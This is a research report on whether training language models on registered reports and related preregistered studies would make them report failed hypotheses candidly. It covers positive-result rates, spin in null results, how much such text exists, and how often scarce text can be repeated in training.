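Many of these preregistrations also did little to constrain the authors. Of the 134 preregistered articles that stated a hypothesis, 80 had none in the original plan, and 13 had a different one. Twelve articles left out a hypothesis that was in the plan, and in seven of them the results did not support it. Training data drawn from these articles would lack those seven failures, though anyone could find them by opening the plans.

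### Parapsychology as a test case

Parapsychologists test for psychic abilities such as seeing the future. Most scientists think that no such abilities exist. If they are right, every hypothesis in the field is false, and a fair test at the usual threshold should succeed about 5% of the time by chance. Any success rate well above that would have to come from flawed experiments, flexible analysis or selective publication. Riskier hypotheses also couldn't explain a lower success rate in registered reports, since all the hypotheses would be false.

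The *European Journal of Parapsychology* ran an early form of registered report from 1976 to 1993. Unlike the modern format, it had no second round of review, and the journal seems not to have kept the study plans. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) compared 25 of these papers with 35 ordinary papers from the same journal. In the registered reports, 11 of 131 hypotheses (8.4%) had a statistically significant result, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the ordinary papers.

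Before the coders saw the papers, an assistant removed the page that identified the registered reports, so this count avoids the main weakness of O'Mahony's coding. Differences in topic and publication date did not explain the gap. The confidence interval for the registered reports' success rate runs from 4.0% to 16.8%, which includes the 5% expected by chance. If psychic abilities don't exist, most of the successes in the ordinary papers were false, and registration removed most of the excess over chance.

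The newer comparison, by Wiseman and Watt, covers a registry at the University of Edinburgh that opened in 2012. Its staff review each confirmatory plan, almost always ask for revisions, and then post the plan publicly. Researchers can't withdraw a plan once testing has begun. The 38 registered studies with results supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 (46.6%) in unregistered papers from the same journals. This looks like evidence that preregistration can lower the share of supported hypotheses even without a promise to publish, since the registry makes none.

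Wiseman and Watt attribute the Edinburgh figures to careful review and permanent plans, which most psychology registries lack. But they took results from the registry as well as from published papers, so they could count null results that no journal printed. Van den Akker and colleagues counted only published studies. The Edinburgh figures may therefore come from collecting nearly all the results, however good the plans are. If so, the registry's own entries would make better training text than the journal articles that came out of it.

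The 16% is also well above 5%. Some of these experiments may have had flaws that no plan would fix, such as participants picking up information through their ordinary senses. Researchers had not yet reported results for eight of the 53 confirmatory studies and had abandoned another five. Watt helped found the registry, and the two authors did the coding themselves, apparently without hiding which studies were registered.

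### Large heart trials before and after registration

Medicine made registration compulsory long before psychologists adopted it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the main measure used to judge a treatment. All 25 trials published in 2000 or later had been registered before publication, and two (8%) found such a benefit.

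Registration requires researchers to name the primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the investigators had been free to choose their main outcome afterward, nearly half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the old rate. Selective publication is a less likely explanation, because most of the institute's large trials are published regardless of their results.

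Still, registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also have caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin rule out a switch from placebos to effective comparison drugs, because the share of placebo trials barely changed. They take two other possibilities more seriously. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running the trials. They say their study cannot show that registration caused the drop.

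On their list, about half of the earlier trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can shift more easily than it can prevent heart attacks or deaths. Only four of the later trials did. This change does not account for the drop either, because among trials whose primary outcome was a clinical event, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

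Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have had mixed results. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* (2009) found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered trials, even after adjusting for sample size, blinding and industry funding. Wiseman and Watt describe another comparison that found no difference. They also describe two in which unregistered trials reported larger effects, one covering trials in Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical treatments, and the other covering orthodontics. The fall from 57% to 8% is therefore not a reliable estimate of how registration affects trials in general.

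### Why the rates differ

Supporters of registered reports favor the explanation that the format reduces bias, both by getting null results into print and by preventing flexible analysis. The heart trials are evidence for the second effect, since selective publication played little part there. O'Mahony also checked 12 registered reports and 12 standard articles for hypotheses that the authors had made up after seeing the data. Some of the standard articles showed signs of this and none of the registered reports did, though the sample is tiny.

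Registered reports also include more replications, which often fail. In the preliminary data from Scheel's talk, 42 of the 68 registered reports contained a replication, and none of the standard articles did. The positive-result rate was 36% for those 42, the same as in the project that repeated 100 psychology studies, and 54% for the other 26. Allen and Mehler found a smaller difference, with support for 34% of hypotheses in replications and 45.5% in new research.

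Replications therefore explain only a small part of the gap. According to O'Mahony, leaving them out of Scheel and colleagues' final data raises the rate from about 44% to 50%, still 46 points below the rate for standard articles.

O'Mahony's matching did not remove the imbalance in replications. Half of the registered reports contained some kind of replication, compared with 31% of the standard articles, and 28% directly repeated someone else's study, compared with 3%. If replications succeed 18 percentage points less often than new studies, as in Scheel's talk, an imbalance of 19 to 25 points would account for roughly 3 to 5 points of the 32-point gap.

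Researchers might also save their riskier ideas for registered reports, because a promise to publish helps them more when they doubt that a hypothesis will hold up. No study has measured this directly, but the earlier formula for replication rates also applies to original studies and limits how much this could explain. Even if every hypothesis is true, the share that finds support cannot exceed the studies' power, their chance of detecting a true effect. A rate of 96% would therefore require at least 96% power, even if researchers tested only true hypotheses. Psychology is known for low power, so caution in choosing hypotheses cannot by itself produce that rate. Counting partial support as support explains some of it, but selective publication or flexible analysis probably explains a good deal of the rest.

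The limits are looser for the matched comparison, where the success rate was 78% in standard articles and 46% in registered reports. With 90% power, those rates would mean that about 86% of the hypotheses in standard articles were true, compared with about 50% in registered reports. That would be a big difference in how boldly researchers choose their hypotheses, but it is possible. With 80% power, 97% of the hypotheses in standard articles would have to be true, which is much harder to believe. The standard articles probably did have lower power. Only 14% of them used a statistical method to plan their sample size, compared with 51% of the registered reports, and the median planned sample, where stated, was 63 in standard articles and 144 in registered reports. Registered reports had a lower success rate even though their larger samples should make true effects easier to find.

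Researchers who choose a demanding format may also be more careful than their colleagues and might have reported more null results anyway. O'Mahony found few differences in seniority or location between the two groups of authors, but those are poor measures of care.

Matching therefore makes differences between journals and publication years an unlikely cause of the 32-point gap, and the remaining imbalance in replications is too small to explain it. Matching does not show how much of the gap comes from reduced bias and how much from the choice of hypotheses, because authors chose which format to use. The parapsychology results are the best evidence that reduced bias explains a large part of it, at least for readers who are confident that psychic abilities do not exist.

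If registered reports have a lower success rate because they are less biased, training on them should bring a model's estimate of how often hypotheses succeed closer to the truth. If the rate is lower because researchers use the format for replications and unlikely hypotheses, the model would learn a rate that is accurate for those studies but too low for others. Either way, 44% is the success rate of one kind of article in one group of fields, and developers should not treat it as the rate at which scientific hypotheses are true.

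### The rates side by side

The percentages below are positive-result rates. The remainder includes unclear results and, in the rows that count only full support, partial support as well.

| Comparison | Sample | What counts as a success | Registered or preregistered | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | 71 registered reports, 152 standard psychology articles | First hypothesis has full or partial support | 44% | 96% |
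| Allen and Mehler | 113 registered reports in psychology and biomedicine | Each stated hypothesis that has support | 39.5% | None of their own |
| O’Mahony | 140 registered reports, 241 matched standard articles | Average share of an article's hypotheses with full or partial support | 46% | 78% |
| O’Mahony, full support only | Same articles | Average share with full support | 35% | 62% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Psychology; registered reports mixed with preregistered studies | First hypothesis has support | 64% | 79% |
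| Toth and colleagues | Psychology; same mixture | Each formal hypothesis that has support | 48% | 66% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | 193 pairs of psychology studies, no registered reports | Each planned hypothesis, or each reported result if there was no plan | 69% | 68% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 134 preregistered and 1,072 other sports science articles | Article's hypothesis has full support | 45.5% | 56.7% |
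| Bennett and colleagues, partial support included | Same articles | Full or partial support | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot | 25 early registered reports, 35 other parapsychology papers | Each formal hypothesis with a significant result | 8.4% | 28.4% |
| Wiseman and Watt | 38 studies in a reviewed registry, 71 other parapsychology papers | Each formal hypothesis that has support | 16% | 46.6% |
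| Kaplan and Irvin | 25 registered heart trials, 30 earlier unregistered ones | Significant benefit on the primary outcome | 8% | 57% |

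## Do these texts report failure plainly, or only more often?

Registered reports contain more failed hypotheses than standard articles, but a model trained on them also learns how their authors describe those failures. If the authors explain away a failed prediction, or present a weak null result as proof of no effect, upweighting their articles would teach the model to do the same.

### What a model could imitate

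In a well-written registered report, the authors state a prediction, report whether the results support it, disclose any departures from the plan, and label any unplanned analyses. A model that reported its own experiments this way would be fairly candid.

In standard articles the results nearly always support the hypothesis, so a model can guess the outcome without using the data. Researchers write the introduction to a registered report before they know the results, so it reveals much less about them. To predict the conclusion, the model has to rely more on the reported data, which is roughly the habit the proposal is meant to teach. This is an inference from how training works, and nobody seems to have tested it.

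### A registered report that went wrong

Field, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of preregistration on trust in empirical research findings*, asked whether researchers trust findings more when they come from preregistered studies and registered reports. They emailed each psychologist one of six descriptions of an invented experiment on caffeine. The description mentioned a plan posted in advance, a protocol that a journal had reviewed and accepted before the study began, or no plan at all. It also presented the researcher as either a past collaborator of the reader or a stranger. Participants rated their trust in the results from 1 to 9.

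Before describing the methods, the team states that it "expected that RR [registered report] evokes the most trust in participants overall". A pilot study had strongly supported this prediction.

The main study lost most of its data because 445 of the 654 people who finished it failed questions checking whether they had noticed what the description said about the plan and the researcher. The team wanted 80 usable participants per version, but only 12 remained in each of the two versions that described a preregistered plan.

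The team analyzed the rest with Bayes factors, which measure how far the data should shift the odds between competing explanations. The explanations in which preregistration affected trust had a combined probability of 0.60 before the data (odds of 1.5 to 1) and 0.35 afterward (odds of about 0.54 to 1). The Bayes factor is 0.54 / 1.5 = 0.36, so the data favored the explanations without that effect by about 2.8 to 1, which is weak evidence.

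The abstract contrasts this outcome with the prediction: "Contrary to our expectations, we report ambiguous Bayes factors". In its closing remarks, the team calls the results "disappointing in that they are uninformative". It doesn't conclude that preregistration has no effect on trust, because so few participants could not have shown that. Without the check questions, the team would have had a null result from 654 people and no sign that most of them might have missed the point of the description.

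Under the heading "Sampling strategy deviation", the authors explain that they found their groups too small, ran a preliminary analysis, consulted the journal, and then recruited more people. Readers need to know this because, in many kinds of analysis, checking the results before deciding to collect more data makes a false positive more likely. Under "Unregistered (exploratory) analysis", they repeat the test with everyone who finished, as a reviewer suggested. The results were similar, and they report them in addition to the planned analysis.

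The wording is not perfect. The authors write that the average ratings show no pattern "other than a weak trend towards the same findings as in the pilot study". A weak trend means very little with groups of 12, and mentioning it nudges the reader back toward the failed prediction. The authors also "remain of the opinion" that registered reports and preregistered studies are more trustworthy. This doesn't contradict their data, because the study measured whether researchers trust such work, not whether they should. But a model trained on this text could learn to follow every failed result with reassurance.

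Elsewhere the authors are too vague about evidence against one of their hypotheses. They describe the evidence on their main hypotheses as ambiguous and cite the lowest grade on a standard scale for Bayes factors. That grade fits the result for preregistration, but the Bayes factor for familiarity with the researcher was 0.14, or about 7 to 1 against an effect, which is one grade higher on the same scale.

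The article even reprints in full a conventional success story, an invented caffeine study that includes the words "As predicted, the caffeine group had a significantly higher error rate". A model trained on this article would also be trained to predict those words.

Field later described the experience in *On the Beauty of Publishing an Ugly Registered Report*, a post on Bayesian Spectacles. When Field first saw the results, they looked as if the conditions had been mixed up, but several checks gave the same answer. Field also mentions that two co-authors had strongly opposed making the study materials more complex. In the article, the team lists the new materials as a possible reason for the failure but doesn't mention the disagreement. The post may be more useful than the polished article for a model that will run its own experiments, because it shows a researcher getting an unwelcome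 result, looking for a mistake and accepting the answer.

Field's team is probably more candid than most, since its members study research methods and favor the format they were writing about.

### Departures from the plan

Preregistered articles often don't disclose changes to their plans. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two studies followed the plan completely, and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each left at least one deviation undisclosed. The most common were changes to the statistical analysis (13 studies) and to the rules for excluding participants (12).

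Some of the disclosures are good examples of plain reporting. One team had planned to test 80 children and reported 81 because it had "mistakenly recruited an extra child". Another team excluded four people under a rule that was not in its plan, said so, and added that including them did not change the results.

Registered reports may do better than these 27 studies, whose plans nobody had reviewed, but the one large check that includes registered reports is not encouraging. *A registered report of preregistration practices in studies of electroencephalogram (EEG)*, by Clayson, Carbine and colleagues, found 385 preregistered studies and registered reports that record electrical activity in the brain, of which 92 had led to published papers. According to The Transmitter's newsletter *Null and Noteworthy*, only 15 of the 92 papers fully followed their registrations. On average, the papers matched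 60% of what the researchers had registered. These figures combine the two formats, so they could hide a better record for registered reports.

Clayson calls the 60% disheartening because an earlier study of his found that papers in the field included 63% of the details that reporting guidelines recommend. But the similar percentages do not show that preregistration changed nothing, because the earlier study compared papers with general guidelines and the new one compares them with their own plans. Clayson thinks busy researchers don't bother to report small changes they expect to make no difference, and he does not suspect fraud.

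An undisclosed deviation from the plan is invisible in the article, so a model learns nothing about candor from it. If developers added the plan to the training text, the model would see a plan followed by an inaccurate account of what the researchers did, which is arguably a worse lesson. Developers could instead use the plans to select only articles whose authors followed them or disclosed every change. That would leave three of the 27 studies in Claesen and colleagues' sample.

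O'Mahony's matched comparison gives a better picture of registered reports. They separated unplanned analyses from planned ones more consistently than standard articles did. More of them also checked, as Field's team did, whether an experimental manipulation had worked (34%, compared with 18% of standard articles). In articles with such checks, the manipulations passed an average of 77% of them in registered reports and 95% in standard articles.

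The lower pass rate may be the thesis's best evidence of candor in registered reports, because a failed check is easy to leave out of a standard article. It could also mean that their manipulations were weaker, perhaps because more of these studies were replications that reused other people's materials. O'Mahony also warns that deciding what counted as a check was highly subjective.

### Predictions too vague to fail

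An outcome can count against a prediction only if the prediction is specific enough. According to O'Mahony, Scheel and colleagues found 64 different phrases introducing 97 hypotheses, although most of the hypotheses in registered reports used familiar words such as "hypothesis", "replicate" or "test". This variety makes hypotheses harder to count, but it may not matter much for training. It could even help, since a model that sees the same kind of statement in many wordings is less likely to rely on one stock phrase.

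Vagueness is a bigger problem. Scheel (2022) argues in *Why most psychological research findings are not even wrong* that most claims in the psychology literature are too poorly specified to test. O'Mahony reports that Scheel found the same fault in registered reports. Many hypotheses were so unclear that Scheel could not determine how the authors had tested them, and the wording of a hypothesis often changed between sections of the article. Scheel usually could not verify the authors' claims that they had evidence on their hypotheses.

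Registered reports did not state their hypotheses more clearly than standard articles, although O'Mahony expected them to because Stage 1 review should catch unclear hypotheses. In articles with at least one hypothesis, O'Mahony could clearly identify an average of 69% of the hypotheses in registered reports and 68% in standard articles. The coders had to infer the rest from research questions or aims. Plans filed without review may be less clear, since O'Mahony cites a study in which agreement between coders on the number of hypotheses in a preregistration was as low as 14%.

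Yet O'Mahony's coders could usually tell whether a hypothesis was supported. On average, the outcome was unclear for only 3% of hypotheses in registered reports and 6% in standard articles. These results are compatible with Scheel's, because readers can often tell whether the authors think a prediction failed without being able to check that the data show it. A model trained on such text could learn to report failures plainly without learning to connect them to the evidence.

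### Spin and misread null results

Research on spin deals mostly with standard medical articles. *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts* notes that spin is not uncommon in these articles, but that researchers know little about what it looks like at the sentence level. *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration* defines its own categories, because inquiries to experts found no existing database of examples. The categories include explaining away non-significant results, calling results "excellent", and highlighting only the significant findings. The "weak trend" in the article by Field and colleagues would be a mild case of explaining away a non-significant result.

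Another category is claiming that two treatments are equally effective because the difference between them was not significant. Ellis (2022), in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, points out that a non-significant result is compatible with every effect inside the confidence interval, not just with no effect.

Suppose 30 people take a nap and 30 do not, and the nappers later recall an average of two more words from a list, with a 95% confidence interval from one fewer to five more. The difference is not significant, but the data fit a benefit of four words as well as they fit no benefit, since zero and four are equally far from the observed difference of two. "Naps do not improve recall" would therefore misreport this null result.

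Even writers who want to publicize null results make this mistake. The issue of The Transmitter's newsletter that covers Clayson's study ends with seven short items, five of which report a null result. One says that dogs "do no better at remembering the association after sleeping", and another that socioeconomic status "does not affect" risk-taking in adolescents. All five are general statements in the present tense, without a sample size or margin of error. The original papers may be more careful, but a model trained on summaries like these would learn to overstate null results, as some models already do.

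No study appears to have compared registered reports with standard articles for hype or hedging. O'Mahony's coders have already copied out the authors' own words about whether the data supported each hypothesis. Someone could use the passages about failed hypotheses to count how often authors state the failure directly, explain it away or treat it as proof of no effect.

The closest existing evidence is a 2021 study by Soderberg and colleagues, which Ellis summarizes. In the study, 353 researchers gave blinded ratings to 29 registered reports and 57 standard papers on 19 measures of quality. The registered reports scored higher on average on all 19, though there was no clear difference in novelty or creativity. The advantage was largest for the rigor of the methods and analysis, at about one point on a scale from −4 to +4.

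Some of the standard papers in that study came from the same authors as the registered reports, which helps to separate the effect of the format from that of the people who choose it. According to O'Mahony, 90% of the registered reports explained how the authors had planned their sample size, compared with only 29% of the standard papers by the same authors, so careful authors alone can't explain the difference. The ratings are good evidence that registered reports describe better research, but weaker evidence that they word failures plainly, because a rigorous study can still have a flattering conclusion.

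### Which format makes the best training text?

The nap result would look very different in each of the main sources.

| Format | How the result might appear | What the model would see |
|---|---|---|
| Registered report | "We predicted that a nap would improve recall. The nap group recalled 2.0 more words (95% CI −1.0 to 5.0). This does not support our prediction, but a useful benefit remains possible." | Prediction, data and conclusion |
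| Trial registry entry | Words recalled: nap 16.0, no nap 14.0; difference 2.0 (95% CI −1.0 to 5.0); 30 participants per group | Data |
| Short null-result note | "Naps do not improve memory for words." | Conclusion |

Registry entries contain almost no prose, so they leave little room for spin, but they also can't show a model how to describe a disappointing result in words. Developers could have a person or another model turn the entries into sentences, but then the candor of the text would depend on that writer. If a model did the writing, it might add the overgeneralization that the training is supposed to remove.

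Short notes have the opposite weakness when, like the newsletter items, they give a conclusion without the data. But they can include the data. Emily Jones, a neuroscientist who commented on Clayson's study in The Transmitter, suggests that researchers with a null result should record it on their registration, even if they never publish a paper. The note would then appear next to the original plan, and if it also gave the size of the difference and the confidence interval, its few lines would contain nearly everything a candid report needs.

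Registered reports contain all the parts of a candid account, but candid sentences make up only a small share of the text. The methods sections in O'Mahony's sample averaged about 1,560 words, compared with about 1,220 in standard articles, and the reports also include introductions, discussions and reference lists. Upweighting whole articles would therefore mostly upweight descriptions of procedures. Developers could instead extract each prediction with its result, the authors' conclusion and any deviations, which would also let them leave out passages like the invented caffeine study.

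## How much of this text exists, and how far can it be upweighted?

Journals have probably published between 1,000 and 3,000 registered reports, which is very little text for training a language model. Developers can compensate by repeating the same articles many times in training, but the model starts to memorize an article that is repeated too often. The limit on upweighting therefore depends on how many articles exist and how many repetitions still help.

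### Counting registered reports

Nobody has published a complete, current count of registered reports. Hardwicke and Ioannidis, in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, found 91 completed reports as of February 2018. O'Mahony verified 359 published by October 2020, but the true number was probably higher because O'Mahony had initially capped the collection at 400. By 2021 the total was at least 591. If journals have published 200 to 400 a year since then, there are now about 1,600 to 2,600, but that annual rate is a guess. Armstrong and Rothman (2025), in *Limited Evidence on Current Uptake of Registered Reports*, searched the literature and found little data on recent uptake in psychology.

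Counts of journals that accept registered reports make the supply of text look larger than it is. In July 2023, 278 journals accepted them as a regular option, according to *Registered report adoption in academic journals*. The Center for Open Science now lists more than 300, including some that offered the format only for a single special issue. As of 2021, only 94 journals had published a registered report.

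Reports also take a long time to appear. Hardwicke and Ioannidis surveyed 29 journals that had received 334 study plans by July 2017. The journals had accepted 87 of them in principle, but only 32 finished reports were published or in press. The remaining teams still had to finish their studies and write them up.

Developers should treat the largest collection of articles labeled "Registered Report" with caution. It contains 672 articles and belongs to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals with 24 titles on the Center for Open Science's list. But JMIR asks only that authors publish a protocol, "ideally before data collection", whereas the Center for Open Science requires peer review before anyone observes the outcomes.

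O'Mahony also found that JMIR had given registered report ID numbers to papers whose protocols had appeared in other publishers' journals, so JMIR had never promised to publish their results. O'Mahony removed 40 articles from the thesis database because it was hard to tell which ones qualified. JMIR has since changed how it links articles to protocols, which makes checking easier, but a developer who downloaded all 672 could still be adding hundreds of articles that don't meet the usual definition.

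### Mostly psychology

Most registered reports come from psychology and, to a lesser extent, neuroscience. O'Mahony's 359 also include some from cancer biology, politics and finance. In the 2023 count, the share of journals offering the format ranged from 0 to 7% across major fields, with psychology and psychiatry at the top. In experimental psychology it reached 34%. No more than 1% of journals in medicine, economics and social science had adopted the format, even though large replication projects in all three fields had found disappointing results.

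Registered reports are rare even in psychology. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* describes a search of titles and abstracts from 12 journals for phrases such as "registered report". The search found 82 articles among roughly 58,600, or 0.14%, and some of the 82 may only have been preregistered.

Almost no registered reports exist in AI, the field whose failed experiments an AI scientist is most likely to report. In a column for *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Gundersen checked the 20 top-ranked AI journals and found that none accepted registered reports. Gundersen also searched *Royal Society Open Science*, a general journal that does accept them, and found none about AI. The column is a few years old, and the Center for Open Science's list of journals that accept registered reports now includes *PeerJ Computer Science* and one section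 of *Frontiers in Computer Science*, so a few may exist by now.

AI has few registered reports even though most of its research is experimental. An earlier survey by Gundersen and a colleague found that 81% of papers at top AI conferences were experimental. Gundersen argues that the format fits AI badly because researchers want to publish new ideas before someone else does, and waiting for a review of the plan slows them down. Most AI conferences also have one deadline and one round of review, which leaves no time to run an experiment between a review of the plan and a review of the results. These obstacles will probably remain, so developers shouldn't count on AI researchers to produce many registered reports soon.

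In June 2026, *Nature* decided to accept registered reports from all its disciplines, which should eventually broaden the supply. According to *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines*, the format had been largely for confirmatory research, but the journal will now also consider projects such as large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods. Some of these projects will not test a hypothesis, so they may add fewer failed predictions than the psychology articles do.

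Registered reports from the newly included disciplines will also take time to appear. Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines* notes that the expansion followed *Nature*'s first completed registered report, a study of how social media algorithms influenced users' perceptions during the 2024 US presidential election. For the next few years, then, a model trained on registered reports would be trained mainly on accounts of experiments on people. It might get better at describing a failed memory experiment but no better at describing a failed training run, much as extra code in midtraining did little to improve performance on other subjects.

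### Why they are hard to find

A developer can't collect these articles by searching for "registered report", because some never use the term and some articles that use it aren't registered reports. O'Mahony started by checking every paper in the Center for Open Science's library and kept 177. O'Mahony then searched each journal on the Center's list, emailed people to confirm doubtful cases, and set up alerts for seven phrases, including "preregistered direct replication" and "pre-results review". Even after exclusions, the resulting collection was much larger than the Center's library, which held 194 papers when O'Mahony wrote the thesis.

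Journal labels don't reliably identify finished registered reports. F1000Research, a publishing platform, labels the plan a "Study Protocol" and the finished report a "Research Article", a label an ordinary paper might also have. Some Cambridge University Press journals publish accepted plans as separate articles. These would match a search for registered reports, but they contain no results, so a model can't learn from them how to report a failure.

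Training a classifier would help find registered reports, but they are so rare that even an accurate classifier could flag mostly other articles. Suppose 0.14% of 58,600 articles, or 82, are registered reports. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest would return 78 registered reports and 585 other articles, so just 12% of its selection would be correct. Most of the mistakes would be standard articles, in which the hypothesis is nearly always supported. People or a second, stricter model would have to check everything it flagged.

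Researchers are building a database that would make much of this work unnecessary. SIPS's *HC3* (2025) announced a hackathon on the problem at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. Its organizers wanted a maintained list of all published registered reports, while other teams worked on getting journals to record the format in their metadata. Krenzer, a researcher at Duke University, reports that the group has since started a shared library, defined what to record about each article, and begun developing machine learning tools to find and collect them. A 2026 hackathon was to extend coverage to more journals and fields and plan for long-term maintenance. The database would give developers a reliable count and confirmed examples for testing a classifier.

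### Registry entries, preregistered studies and null-result papers

Trial registries contain far more material. MedDeviceGuide (2026), an industry site, gives official figures showing that ClinicalTrials.gov held 593,334 studies as of July 10, 2026, of which 79,112 (13%) had posted results. These entries are easy to find because the registry marks which ones have results.

Because the entries contain so little prose, developers might pair each one with its journal article, but many of the links are missing. *Unreported links between trial registrations and published articles* (2017) explains that authors often give the registration number in the text of an article, but the bibliographic database leaves it out. The study used 90 registrations with unreported links to test a method that ranks articles by how closely their wording resembles the registry entry. Someone still has to confirm the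 matches, but they don't have to write a separate search for every trial.

Researchers have also filed more than 100,000 preregistrations on the Open Science Framework (OSF), according to the Center for Open Science, which runs the platform. These are plans rather than reports, and many did not lead to a published article. *An Inception Cohort Study Quantifying How Many Registered Studies are Published* (Ensinck and Lakens) examined 315 OSF registrations and found that 169 were for research studies, 104 of which had been published. It estimates a publication rate of 58% for all registrations before November 2017.

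If later registrations are similar, 100,000 of them would correspond to about 54,000 studies, about 31,000 of them published. The number of articles is probably lower, because one article can report several registered studies. It is still many times the number of registered reports, but preregistration without a promise to publish has a much less certain effect on how often articles report failure.

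Null-result journals and workshops add little text, though no one seems to have published a total. Machine learning has had at least two recurring workshops of this kind, *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* and the *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* (natural language processing). A year's proceedings typically contain tens of papers, so ten volumes would contain a few hundred. These papers may still be worth including because they describe failures that registered reports almost never cover, such as a new training method that doesn't beat the old one.

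### From articles to repetitions

Whether 1,000 articles is enough depends on how large a share of training they are supposed to fill. Let U be the number of unique tokens in the scarce text, T the total number of tokens in the training run, and h the share of the run that the developer wants the scarce text to supply. The number of times the model must read each article is

r = h × T / U.

A long article of about 7,500 words comes to roughly 10,000 tokens, so 1,000 registered reports contain about 10 million. Suppose a developer wants them to make up 1% of a midtraining run of 50 billion tokens. The run then needs 500 million tokens of registered reports, and

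r = 0.01 × 50 billion / 10 million = 50.

If 1,000 of these articles made up 1% of a 50-billion-token run, the model would train on each article 50 times. With 2,000 articles, it would train on each 25 times. For 1,000 articles, the same 1% share would require 100 passes in a run of 100 billion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's midtraining, and 5,900 passes in Olmo 3's full pretraining.

The same formula gives the largest share that a fixed number of passes allows. With 1,000 articles in a run of 50 billion tokens, four passes give a share of 0.08% and 20 passes give 0.4%. The share is larger in a shorter run, and with only one billion tokens, 15 passes would make up 15% of the text. Researchers who only want to test whether registered reports have any effect could therefore use a short run, though the result might not carry over to a long one.

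The formula also slightly undercounts the passes. Web collections include many open-access articles, so a model's pretraining data will probably have included some of these reports already.

### How many passes still help?

Researchers measure the benefit of repeating scarce text by the model's loss on unseen text of the same kind. Loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the actual next token. At first, repetition lowers this loss. After too many passes, the loss rises because the model is memorizing particular documents instead of learning what they have in common.

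An older rule of thumb limits repetition to about four passes. It comes from 2023 experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues that repeated the entire training set. Upweighting registered reports is different because only a small part of the data repeats and the rest is always new. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, using more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of text in one language or on one subject with a practically unlimited supply of general web text.

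The scarce text could be repeated far more often than the old rule suggests. The best number of passes was as high as 15 to 20, because the steady supply of new web text made memorization less of a problem. Whether loss started to rise depended on the number of passes (r), regardless of how the run reached that number. A 10% share of the training mix that is harmless for a large collection might therefore be harmful for a small one, which would repeat more often. A wide range of passes around the best number gave nearly the same loss.

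Their formula for the value of repeated text shows why the gains shrink. It converts repeated tokens into an equivalent number of new ones:

effective tokens = U × (1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/k))).

Here k is a number fitted to the experiments that determines how quickly rereading loses value. Suppose k is 15 and U is 10 million. Four passes are then worth about 37 million new tokens, 15 passes about 101 million, and 50 passes about 154 million. The value never exceeds 160 million, however many passes the model makes. Making 50 passes instead of 15 requires more than three times as much reading but is worth only about 50% more.

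To predict the loss, Sedova and colleagues combine this with the new web text and add a penalty that grows with h. More passes lower the loss as long as the value they add outweighs the penalty plus the value of the web text they displace. After the team fitted the formula to the first half of training, it explained 95% of the weighted variation in the second half for German. For text selected by quality, it explained only 71%. Developers could reasonably use the formula to choose which training runs to try, but they would still need to test those choices by running them.

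*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower limits. They repeated code, mathematics, Wikipedia articles or medical text from one to seven times within a larger body of web text. The loss was lowest with five or six passes for mathematics, four or five for code, and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. The best number of passes was lower for text that was harder to predict (a correlation of −0.94).

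The two teams probably disagree partly because their specialized text made up different shares of the training run. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the unique specialized text was 2.5 to 10% of the run before any repetition. Six passes over the largest set would fill 60% of the run and leave much less room for web text. Sedova and colleagues used much smaller shares. In one case, the best share for 50 million tokens of German was only 1.9%, counting about 20 passes. The 1,000 registered reports would make up 0.02% of the run before repetition, which is much closer to Sedova and colleagues' conditions.

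Li and colleagues, however, found that changing the amount of unique text within the range they tested hardly affected the best number of passes. The kind of text could matter more. Medical text, probably the closest of their four subjects to registered reports, was among the least tolerant of repetition. Yet when Sedova and colleagues mixed scientific papers and Wikipedia articles with web text, they got good results with 17 passes over the papers and 35 over the smaller Wikipedia set. So the evidence on scientific text ranges from about three passes to 17.

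None of these values reaches the 50 passes that a 1% share would require, so that share looks too ambitious for 1,000 articles. Fifteen to 20 passes would give a share of 0.3 to 0.4%, and three or four would give 0.06 to 0.08%. Fifty passes may be less excessive than it seems, though, because the best number of passes rose when the scarce set was smaller or the run was longer.

### Larger models and later training stages

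The models people use are far larger than the ones in these experiments, and the effect of model size on how many times scarce text can be repeated seems to depend on whether the amount of training text grows too. Sedova and colleagues found that the text should be repeated fewer times for larger models. Li and colleagues found that it can be repeated slightly more, but only when the training text grew in proportion to the model. They also confirmed that a larger model memorizes the text sooner if the amount of training text stays the same, so the two findings can both be right.

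For midtraining, the answer therefore depends on the size of the model the developer plans to train. A developer who uses the same 50 billion tokens for a model ten times larger should expect the best number of passes to fall. Larger models still reached a lower loss in Sedova and colleagues' runs before it began to rise, so needing fewer passes doesn't make them a worse choice.

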